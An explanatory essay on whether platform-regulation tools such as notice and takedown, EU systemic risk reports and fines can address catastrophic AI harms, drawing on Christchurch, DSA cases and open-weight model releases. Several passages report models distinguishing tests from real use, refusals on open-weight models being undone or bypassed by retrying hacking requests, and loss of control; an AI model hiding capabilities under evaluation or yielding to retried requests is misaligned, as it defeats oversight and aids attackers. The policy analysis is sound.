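# Diffuse social media harms and catastrophic AI harms: can the same regulatory tools handle both?

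## Two kinds of harm and the tools of platform regulation

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X and TikTok distribute what their users post, and most of the law governing them applies after something has gone wrong. A platform may have to take down an unlawful post once someone complains, publish reports on the harms its service causes, and pay a fine or damages when it breaks the rules or injures someone. These tools developed around diffuse cumulative harm, which is spread over many people, small in each instance and large only in total. Advanced AI could also cause catastrophic harm, which is too large for a society to absorb or compensate in the ordinary way. Legislators now have to decide whether the same tools can work for catastrophic harm, and whether the chance of irreversible harm justifies stricter rules for AI than most platforms have faced.

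People usually come to the subject by arguing that governments acted too late on social media and so should act early on AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on AI with this comparison in May 2023 (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023). Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, told Semafor in June 2026 that "we made this mistake with social media companies", and called protecting children a rare point of agreement between the parties. The security technologist Bruce Schneier had made the fuller case in early 2024, in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* on Schneier on Security. He argued that the biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated, and that it was not yet too late to avoid repeating that mistake with AI. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, drew similar lessons from experience as a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning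 ethics team.

These writers mostly fear that AI will repeat the platform harms of surveillance, manipulation and damage to young people's mental health. Used this way, the comparison is an argument about when to regulate, and it leaves open whether AI needs different tools or only the old ones sooner. Schneier's remedies include transparency rules and civil penalties, both familiar from platform law. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, goes further and calls the potential harm different in kind, citing AI-enabled cyberattacks, help with weapons and disruption of critical infrastructure.

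The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects the comparison. In *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (January 2025), it argues that early regulation would have improved social media only if people had agreed on what a better online world looks like, and they still do not. Some want platforms to remove more speech and others want them to remove less. ITIF adds that rules have unintended effects, such as when a measure against online sex trafficking puts sex workers in danger. The argument about disagreement is strong for speech but weak for catastrophic harms, since hardly anyone disputes that a mass-casualty attack is bad. ITIF also argues that nobody could have predicted today's social media twenty years ago and nobody can predict AI's next twenty years, which applies to both kinds of harm.

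### Four properties of a harm

The contrast between platform harm and AI harm conflates four properties that often vary independently: how concentrated a harm is, how fast it arrives, whether anyone can undo it, and how likely it is.

Diffuse social media harms and catastrophic AI harms differ in how concentrated they are. Schneier cites a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies tracking each Facebook user. No single act of tracking does much damage, but the total is harmful. By contrast, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (the text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).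 Losses to cyber-enabled crime that victims reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI were behind a tenth of that, through a million small frauds, the losses would be about twice California's threshold, but the definition would not cover them because they didn't come from a single incident.

Platform harms took years to become obvious. Vykhrest traces them from the early 2010s, when people credited social media with helping the Arab Spring, to the later crises over Cambridge Analytica's abuse of user data, Russian election interference and incitement to violence in Myanmar. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a much quicker harm, in which a misaligned AI system (one whose behaviour conflicts with its makers' intentions) has access to critical infrastructure and causes widespread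 disruption before anyone can intervene. But platform harms can also move quickly, since a video can spread across a platform in minutes, and some researchers expect an AI catastrophe that would build up over years.

Reversibility is the property people most often confuse with size. Harm is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state with an acceptable amount of money or effort, but it may still be small. A platform that wrongly deletes a post can restore it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. But releasing a harmless open-weight model is also permanent, and it isn't a catastrophe. Vykhrest mentions lawsuits by parents of teenagers who died by suicide after using AI companions. Those deaths are irreversible, and each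 falls on one family. Conversely, a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion worth of equipment could meet California's definition of catastrophe even if the owners could repair the damage within a few years.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes one precautionary principle for irreversible harm, under which regulators pay to keep their options open, and another for catastrophic harm, which focuses on worst cases. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he observes that every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way, so the word must mean more than that to justify precaution.

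Fraud and harassment happen on platforms every day, so a regulator can estimate their likelihood by counting cases. A catastrophic AI outcome has no such record, so estimates of its likelihood rely on forecasts, which depend heavily on what the forecasters were asked.

### What counts as a catastrophic AI outcome

In its findings for SB 53, the legislature names three dangers: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Biological attacks are the best-known form of mass-casualty misuse, in which a person makes or releases a weapon with a model's help. A large cyberattack could come from people using AI or from an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. That could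 happen by accident, or because someone deliberately released a highly autonomous system.

Experts disagree widely about the odds of an AI catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

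Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend on how severe an event must be to count. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about two events. The first was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) 70%, and the general public 35%. The second was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

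Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported much higher numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. With no new safeguards, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic result within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Part of the gap is probably because the study reports averages, which a few high answers pull upward, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Their list of risks is also broader than California's. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed pragmatic safeguards, and two of those, environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, would presumably arrive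 slowly and spread widely, as platform harms do.

### The platform tools

Removal on complaint, or notice and takedown, requires a platform to remove a specific item after someone reports it as unlawful. The complaint comes after publication, so some people have already seen the item. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, notes that AI companies tend to act before there is any output, by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders also see less that they could report. Belli points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, whereas researchers can gather public posts and study what a platform's algorithm promotes. And once thousands of people have copies of an open-weight model, no single host can remove them all.

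Published reports address a different weakness: companies know far more about their services than outsiders do. Platforms at first shared data voluntarily, but Belli lists how they later restricted access. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter withdrew free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. The European Union's Digital Services Act gave researchers a legal right to data access. It also requires the largest platforms to write a systemic risk assessment, which describes the harms their services could cause across society and the measures they are taking against them. For AI, Belli argues, both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act still depend mainly on self-assessment, in which the developer picks the method, runs the tests, decides what counts as harmful and publishes the result. Belli contrasts this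 with European food law, which defines "safe" and has public authorities take samples to check.

Fines and damages make companies pay for harm. A regulator imposes a fine for breaking a rule, while a court awards damages to the people a company has injured. In the United States, Congress has passed little legislation on platforms, so much of the work of regulating them has fallen to judges, according to the newsletter Wake Up To Politics. Critics doubt that penalties have been large enough to matter, and the advocacy group Digital Citizens Alliance likens past ones to a $75 speeding ticket for a multi-millionaire. Catastrophic harm would create the opposite problem, because the company couldn't afford to pay for the damage.

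### Before the fact and after the fact

After-the-fact tools, such as fines, damages and removal on complaint, apply once harm or a breach has occurred. Before-the-fact tools are rules that a company must satisfy before an activity goes ahead, such as a licence or a required test. Published reports do not fit neatly into either category. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, but nobody has to approve the report, and a worrying report does not by itself stop the release.

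*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives the standard economic account of the choice between liability and regulation, based on four considerations. If companies understand their own risks better than the regulator does, it makes sense to let them choose their precautions and hold them liable for the results. Administrative cost often favours liability too, because courts get involved only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect every company. The other two considerations, that a company may be unable to pay in full for the harm it causes and that it may never be sued, favour rules set in advance. Shavell concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

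These considerations conflict for frontier AI. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability, but the worst harms could exceed everything they own, which favours regulation. Legal scholars who prefer regulation also point to the difficulty of controlling AI systems. Matthew Scherer, quoted in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), argues that this difficulty makes it hard to limit harm once a system exists, but no harder to direct its development beforehand.

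After-the-fact tools rely on five conditions. Diffuse harm mostly strains the first two, and only a catastrophe is likely to break the last.

1. Someone notices the harm. People may not connect a slow decline in their wellbeing with an app. With AI, advance warning may fail as well: Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release.

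2. Someone can trace the harm to a responsible party. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call the failure of this condition the "disappearing defendant" problem: an injurer who never reaches court has less reason to take care. Open-weight models make it worse, because people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

3. That party can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. Suppose a company runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm and has $20 billion in assets. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. A safeguard that cost $500 million and removed the risk would be a bargain for society and a loss for the company. Insurance might close the gap, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*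 (2025) finds that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, and treats catastrophic risks as another matter.

4. There is time to correct course. A fine works by changing what happens next, so there has to be a next time, and the company must still be open to change. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, draws this lesson from social media: catching up may be impossible once business models have become entrenched. A former policy official at Twitter and Meta wrote in Fortune (2025) that by the time governments tried to regulate, the platforms were too big and too embedded.

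5. Someone is left to be compensated. This sounds like a debating point until one tries to design a liability rule for extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to build AI, concludes that liability triggered by the existential event itself is useless, because nobody would be alive to pay out. Its alternative is to attach the penalty to an earlier act, such as deploying an unsafe system without independent safety certification, and to make the developer set the money aside before deployment. At that point the liability rule has become, in large part, a before-the-fact rule.

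## The Christchurch video and the limits of notice and takedown

Under notice and takedown, someone who objects to an item, such as a photo or a song, tells the platform where it is and why it is unlawful. The platform reviews the complaint and removes the item if the complaint seems valid, and the user who posted it may be able to appeal. Platforms generally have no legal duty to search for unlawful posts themselves, so they do not have to act until someone finds the item and complains.

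Three laws use notice and takedown in different ways. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, added in 1998, protects a platform from damages for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes infringing files after a proper notice. Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal content. A clear enough notice counts as proof that the platform knew about the item, which can make the platform liable for leaving it up. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers only intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated fakes, but it sets a fixed deadline for removal.

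| | Section 512 | Article 16 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The copyright owner or an agent | Anyone | The person shown, or someone acting for them |
| Deadline | Prompt removal, with no fixed number of hours | A timely decision, with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours after a valid request |
| Which copies | Those the notice identifies | Those the notice identifies | The reported image and known identical copies |
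| Appeal by the user who posted | A counter-notice to the platform | A complaint to most platforms, then an outside dispute body (under other articles of the Act) | None in the Act |

Under section 512, a platform restores a user's file 10 to 14 business days after receiving a counter-notice unless the complainant goes to court. The Take It Down Act has no counter-notice process. A platform that misses the removal deadline risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Platforms therefore have good reason to remove doubtful items and little reason to reconsider them later.

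The 48-hour duty took effect on 19 May 2026. That day the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, opened a website where victims can report platforms that fail to act. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The day after the duty took effect, it sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. These letters described potential violations, such as having no way to request removal, but made no formal finding. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained where victims can complain once the 48 hours have passed.

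### What happened to the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. None of the three laws governed Facebook's response. Two did not exist yet, and the third deals with copyright, which was not at issue. Facebook acted under its own rules but followed much the same steps, and it published unusually detailed figures about them.

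The broadcast lasted 17 minutes. Rosen (2019), a Facebook vice president, said in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that it had fewer than 200 views while it was live and that no viewer reported it in that time. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook reviewed recently ended broadcasts faster only if someone reported them for suicide. This report gave another reason, so it went through the ordinary procedure. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, as Sonderby (2019) said in *Update on New Zealand*. By then it had about 4,000 views.

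Removing the video could not have prevented the killings it showed. A report during the broadcast might have helped, because Facebook's reviewers could have alerted the emergency services. The company prioritized reports about live video for this reason. But someone in a very small audience would have had to report it. Facebook's software also failed to detect the video. Rosen explained that the company had few such recordings to train a detector on, and that a detector sensitive enough to catch them might also flag thousands of streamed video games. He also rejected a broadcast delay, partly because it would delay viewers' reports of an attack.

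Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Removing the original did not affect that copy. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared. The Take It Down Act now gives a platform 48 hours, twice as long, to answer a single request.

So of the copies Facebook found, it stopped about 80% before anyone could see them on the site. The true share was probably lower, because the total excludes copies Facebook never found. Rosen also did not say how many people watched the 300,000 copies that got through, and the figures cover only Facebook.

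### How platforms match copies

Nobody could have reviewed 1.5 million uploads by hand in a day, so Facebook relied on matching, which compares each new upload with material that reviewers have already identified. The software converts an image or video into a hash, a short string of numbers that can be used to recognize copies. Platforms share hashes through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. When one member identifies a terrorist video, it can add the hash to the database, and other members can check uploads against it without exchanging the video. Each company still decides what to remove.

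The simplest kind of fingerprint finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint completely. To catch altered copies, platforms use fingerprints that change only a little when the picture changes a little. One basic method shrinks a frame to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each of the 64 squares is brighter or darker than average. Unrelated pictures will differ on about 32 squares, while a compressed copy may differ from the original on only two or three. The platform has to choose how many differences still count as a match. With a limit of 10, it will catch the compressed copy but could miss one filmed from a television at an angle. A higher limit would catch more of those copies but would also block more innocent videos.

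Some people edited the Christchurch video to defeat the matching, while others filmed their screens or cut the footage into new clips. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well, to catch those whose pictures had changed too much for visual matching. Duties that cover only "known identical copies", such as the one in the Take It Down Act, avoid this problem, but an edited image may need a new complaint.

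Matching works before publication, but only on material that someone has already identified. It could limit the video's spread on participating platforms, but it could not reach copies on people's own computers or on sites that did not cooperate.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone. According to Techdirt, Anthropic did this with two new models in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls on them. After a shutdown, users keep what the model has already produced, including any working attack code, but cannot get more from it.

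Once a developer releases a model's weights (its trained parameters), it can no longer do this. It also loses the ability to monitor for misuse, ban users and strengthen safeguards as weaknesses come to light, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. People can copy the weights to private machines that nobody else can observe. The model may still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to do so when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks. They tried a few more times until it complied.

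Fingerprints would help only a little. A site that hosts models could delete a file of weights and block exact re-uploads, which would make the model harder for casual users to find. But a little further training, or rounding the parameters so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, changes the file while leaving the model able to do nearly everything it could before. Looser matching might catch some altered versions on public sites, as it did with the video, but a private copy never passes through an upload check.

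A model also has no separate dangerous part to remove, because its skill at finding security flaws depends on parameters that it uses for other work too. Another company's model can have the same skill without sharing any of those parameters. The skill isn't unlawful in itself, since programmers need it to repair their software, so there may be no unlawful item for a notice to identify until somebody uses the model in an attack.

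Partial removal also helps less when the feared harm is a catastrophe. If Facebook blocks 80% of the copies of a video, far fewer people see it, and the harm falls roughly in proportion. Suppose instead that 10,000 people each have a copy of a dangerous model and an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for a catastrophic attack. At least one attack is almost certain. Removing 80% of the copies at random leaves 2,000 people and an 86% chance of at least one attack. In practice the result would be worse, because the people planning attacks are the least likely to give up their copies.

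The developer's last chance to act is therefore before release. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, each decided for themselves how much caution was enough at that stage. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company gave selected security partners controlled access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot went further with the model of that name, deliberately reducing its ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) before releasing the weights. That is a stronger measure than teaching a model to refuse, although someone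 with the weights could try to train the ability back in.

### The gap between open and closed models

A developer that keeps its weights private cannot prevent others from releasing a similar model later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and by this measure it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real gap longer.

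The gap appears to be wider for hacking. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so the figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

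AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each test a particular skill, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found its hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, four months earlier. The gap was nearly seven months on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives this result less weight because it ran fewer such tests. The result may still help explain how Z.ai could report that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models at finding known flaws when it was half a year behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

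AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Organisations can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before similarly capable models become available without the same safeguards. A few months is enough to fix a flaw in a web browser, but a hospital or water company with old equipment that is hard to update may need longer.

### Benefits to defenders and added risk

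Supporters of open release reply that defenders get the model too. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the guardrails on American frontier models blocked the work. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. AISI accepts that openness has benefits. An organisation can run an open model without sending data to the developer, and some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

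Supporters also argue that a release should be judged by its added risk, meaning how much more harm is likely with it than without it. Attackers already have other models, ordinary hacking tools and their own expertise. If they can already download an equally capable model, another one changes little. In June, Uren (2026) agreed with Western security agencies in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could restrict powerful AI hacking tools to well-meaning users any longer.

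Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, has tested this argument against events. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, several commentators warned of disaster if its hacking abilities reached criminals. Lambert later argued that even an accidental release of its weights would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. By then GLM-5.3 had reached similar ability, and more than a month after its weights were released there was little public sign of serious damage. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely keeps to the argument, but Lambert admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word for what is coming. In one of his examples, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker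 would still have to get people to visit the site, so finding the flaw is only one step towards doing harm.

A quiet month after a release is good evidence against a prediction of immediate chaos, but much weaker evidence against the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the release created a 5% chance per year of a catastrophic attack, more than 99% of months would still pass without one.

The result of an added-risk comparison also depends on what counts as already available. For an attacker, a closed model is a poor substitute for an equally skilled open one if the closed model's developer monitors use and can ban the account. An open model avoids those controls and may be cheaper. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2. If each release is compared only with the one before, every developer can truthfully say that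 its model adds little to what people can already download, while the total risk keeps rising and nobody can reverse any of the releases.

How much defenders gain also depends on the kind of attack. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it and send the fix to millions of computers. Protecting people against a new pathogen takes far longer, even if the defenders have the same model as the attacker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison.

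## The EU Digital Services Act: risk reports and fines

Notice and takedown deals with one item at a time. The EU's Digital Services Act keeps that tool but also makes the largest platforms examine their services as a whole, including lawful features that can do harm, such as the software that chooses what to show each user next. These duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of its population (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). They cover online shops such as Temu as well as social networks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces them with help from national regulators.

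### The yearly cycle

Each of these companies must write a systemic risk assessment at least once a year. The Act, in the text from the Council of the European Union, lists four kinds of risk: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression; damage to elections, public debate or public security; and harm to public health, children or people's wellbeing, including gender-based violence. The company must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. It must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

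The company must then reduce the risks it has found. It might redesign a feature, change how it selects advertisements or put more staff on moderation. The measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but the Act sets no maximum level for any risk, so a company cannot know in advance exactly how far it must reduce each one.

Every year an outside firm audits the company's compliance at the company's expense. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and in the previous 12 months the auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

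The company must publish its assessment, its countermeasures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators receive the whole text. Because the company doesn't have to publish until after the audit, an assessment may be quite old before outsiders read it. The first assessments came out around the end of 2024, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025).

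Researchers provide another check. Those approved by a national regulator can obtain internal data to study systemic risks, and a wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, can use publicly visible data.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings. Before deciding, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let the company reply. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or 1% for supplying misleading information. A company that still does not comply may face daily penalties. The Commission can also close a case without a fine by making a company's promises binding. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes one such case from November 2026.

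### X, Temu and Meta

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about who had been verified, kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. *European Commission hits Elon Musk’s social network X with €120 million fine* (Armangau, 2025) reports that the Commission fined X €45 million for the checkmarks, €35 million for the archive and €40 million for obstructing researchers. None of the three breaches concerned the quality of X's risk assessment.

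Much of the evidence came from outside the company. A French research institute recorded the advertisements X showed a sample of users in 2023 and 2024, but found only 58% of them in X's advertising archive. The Commission's own research supported this result. Users of the archive also had to wait three minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one. By May 2024, X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data. These details come from the Commission's decision, which a US congressional committee released. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) analyses the decision.

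An EU official told Euronews that the case took two years mainly because the Commission expected a lawsuit and wanted to be ready. X did sue. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US government applied in September 2026 to support the company in court, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine.

The case against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, concerned the risk assessment itself. The Commission opened it on 31 October 2024, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. The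 assessment also failed to examine properly how Temu's recommendations and paid influencers could spread these products.

An independent testing organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf (mystery shopping) to check the company's account. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. Data from customs and product-safety authorities supported these findings, as did earlier tests by the consumer organisation BEUC. Those tests found chemicals called phthalates at up to 240 times the legal limit in toys from the site, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

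The Meta case is still open. The Commission began its proceedings in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, with billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated material to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest that those figures had made money from an investment. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta did not properly assess how probable or severe the risk was and did too little to detect the fake accounts behind the advertisements. The Commission added that Meta had identified the risk, yet it stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four yearly reports. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated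 Press story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can now examine the evidence and reply.

| Company | Subject | Proceedings opened | Outcome so far | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Checkmarks, advertising archive and researchers' access to data | December 2023 | €120 million fine on 5 December 2025 | About 24 months |
| Temu | 2024 risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine on 28 May 2026 | Nearly 19 months |
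| Meta | Scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary finding on 3 December 2026 | At least 31 months, with no decision yet |

These figures leave out the time before a case opens and the time after a fine. BEUC complained about Temu in May 2024, five months before the proceedings began. After the fine, Temu had to submit an action plan. The Commission accepted it on 26 October 2026 and gave the company four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). That assessment should therefore arrive in early 2027, almost three years after the complaint.

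### Why the cycle can work for diffuse harm

Unsafe chargers and scam advertisements are common enough to count, so a regulator can test what a company claims about them. Suppose a marketplace estimates that 1% of its chargers are unsafe. The regulator buys 100 at random, and ten fail. If the company's estimate were right, the chance of ten or more failures would be less than one in a million. The regulator doesn't need the company's data or cooperation to show that the estimate is too low.

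The actual test was rougher than this. The Commission referred to "selected" chargers and published no percentages, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate for the whole site. The test was still enough to undermine Temu's assessment, because Temu had offered little specific evidence of its own. The checks in the X case were easier to repeat. Fabbri points out that researchers could in principle have reached most of the same results without access to confidential information.

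Repeating the assessments also helps. Companies must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, partly so that later assessments can build on earlier ones. If a company introduces advertiser checks one year and users see just as many scams the next, the checks probably aren't working or scammers have found a way round them, and the company can try something else. Temu's action plan includes "reliable metrics" to measure whether its countermeasures reduce the risk.

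Meta's four reports are evidence both for and against the cycle. If the Commission is right, four rounds of assessment failed to make Meta reduce a risk it had already identified. But the reports also gave the Commission a record it could compare from year to year, and the lack of progress became part of its case. During the delay, scammers kept taking people's money, and many victims will never get it back. However, the harm grew gradually, and better checks on advertisers would still protect next year's potential victims.

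### When the event has never happened

An AI developer could write an assessment in the same form, with a severity and a probability for each catastrophic risk, but nobody could check the probability by counting catastrophes. Suppose a developer estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its models will contribute to a catastrophe, while an independent expert estimates 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the developer is right and about 90% if the expert is right, so ten such years would be only weak evidence for the developer's estimate over the expert's.

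Ruling out a 1% yearly risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Even that assumes the risk stays constant, but each new model may change it, so a good record for last year's model is only limited evidence about this year's. A single catastrophe would strongly support the expert, but by then the assessment would have failed at its main purpose.

Auditors could still measure parts of the problem. To cause a catastrophe with a model's help, someone has to try, get past the model's safeguards and then carry out the attack. An auditor can test the safeguards by sending thousands of dangerous requests and counting how many get through. Suppose the audit finds that 1% of serious attackers would get past them. There might be one serious attacker a year or 100, and 0.1% or 10% of those who get the model's help might succeed. The yearly chance of a catastrophe could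 then be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10. Even a perfect audit of the safeguards would not narrow that range, and a real one could miss dangers in a model that can detect when it is being tested.

A regulator can show that a risk assessment is poorly reasoned even when it cannot show that the risk estimate is wrong. The Commission faulted Temu for using general information about its industry instead of evidence about its own service. It could make the same complaint about an AI developer that copied a published forecast into its assessment, or that never tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon. But even a careful assessment of catastrophic risk may be badly wrong. The same limit applies to the safety frameworks that California and New York require frontier developers to publish.

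Fewer outsiders can also take part in the checking. A consumer group can have a toy tested in a laboratory and publish the result without making the toy more dangerous, but a full account of how a model could help someone release a pathogen might itself help an attacker. The Act already lets companies omit information from their published reports if disclosing it would undermine public security. For catastrophic AI risk, that exception could cover the most important evidence, and the public would have to rely on whoever can see the full reports.

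### Two-year procedures and shorter-lived models

Delay matters less when the product under investigation changes little. The Commission opened its case against Meta in 2024, and the advertiser checks it recommended in December 2026 could still reduce the number of scams. AI models don't stay at the frontier for that long. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking. If the Commission took 19 months to rule on a closed model with dangerous hacking abilities, as it did with Temu's assessment, an equally capable open-weight model might already have been available to download for a year. Ordering stronger safeguards on the closed model would then achieve much less.

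A decision about a company's methods would stay useful longer than one about a particular model. If a regulator found that a developer had skipped an important kind of test, the developer could add that test to its next assessment, even if it had already withdrawn the original model. That would help with the risks of future models, provided that the original model had not already caused a catastrophe.

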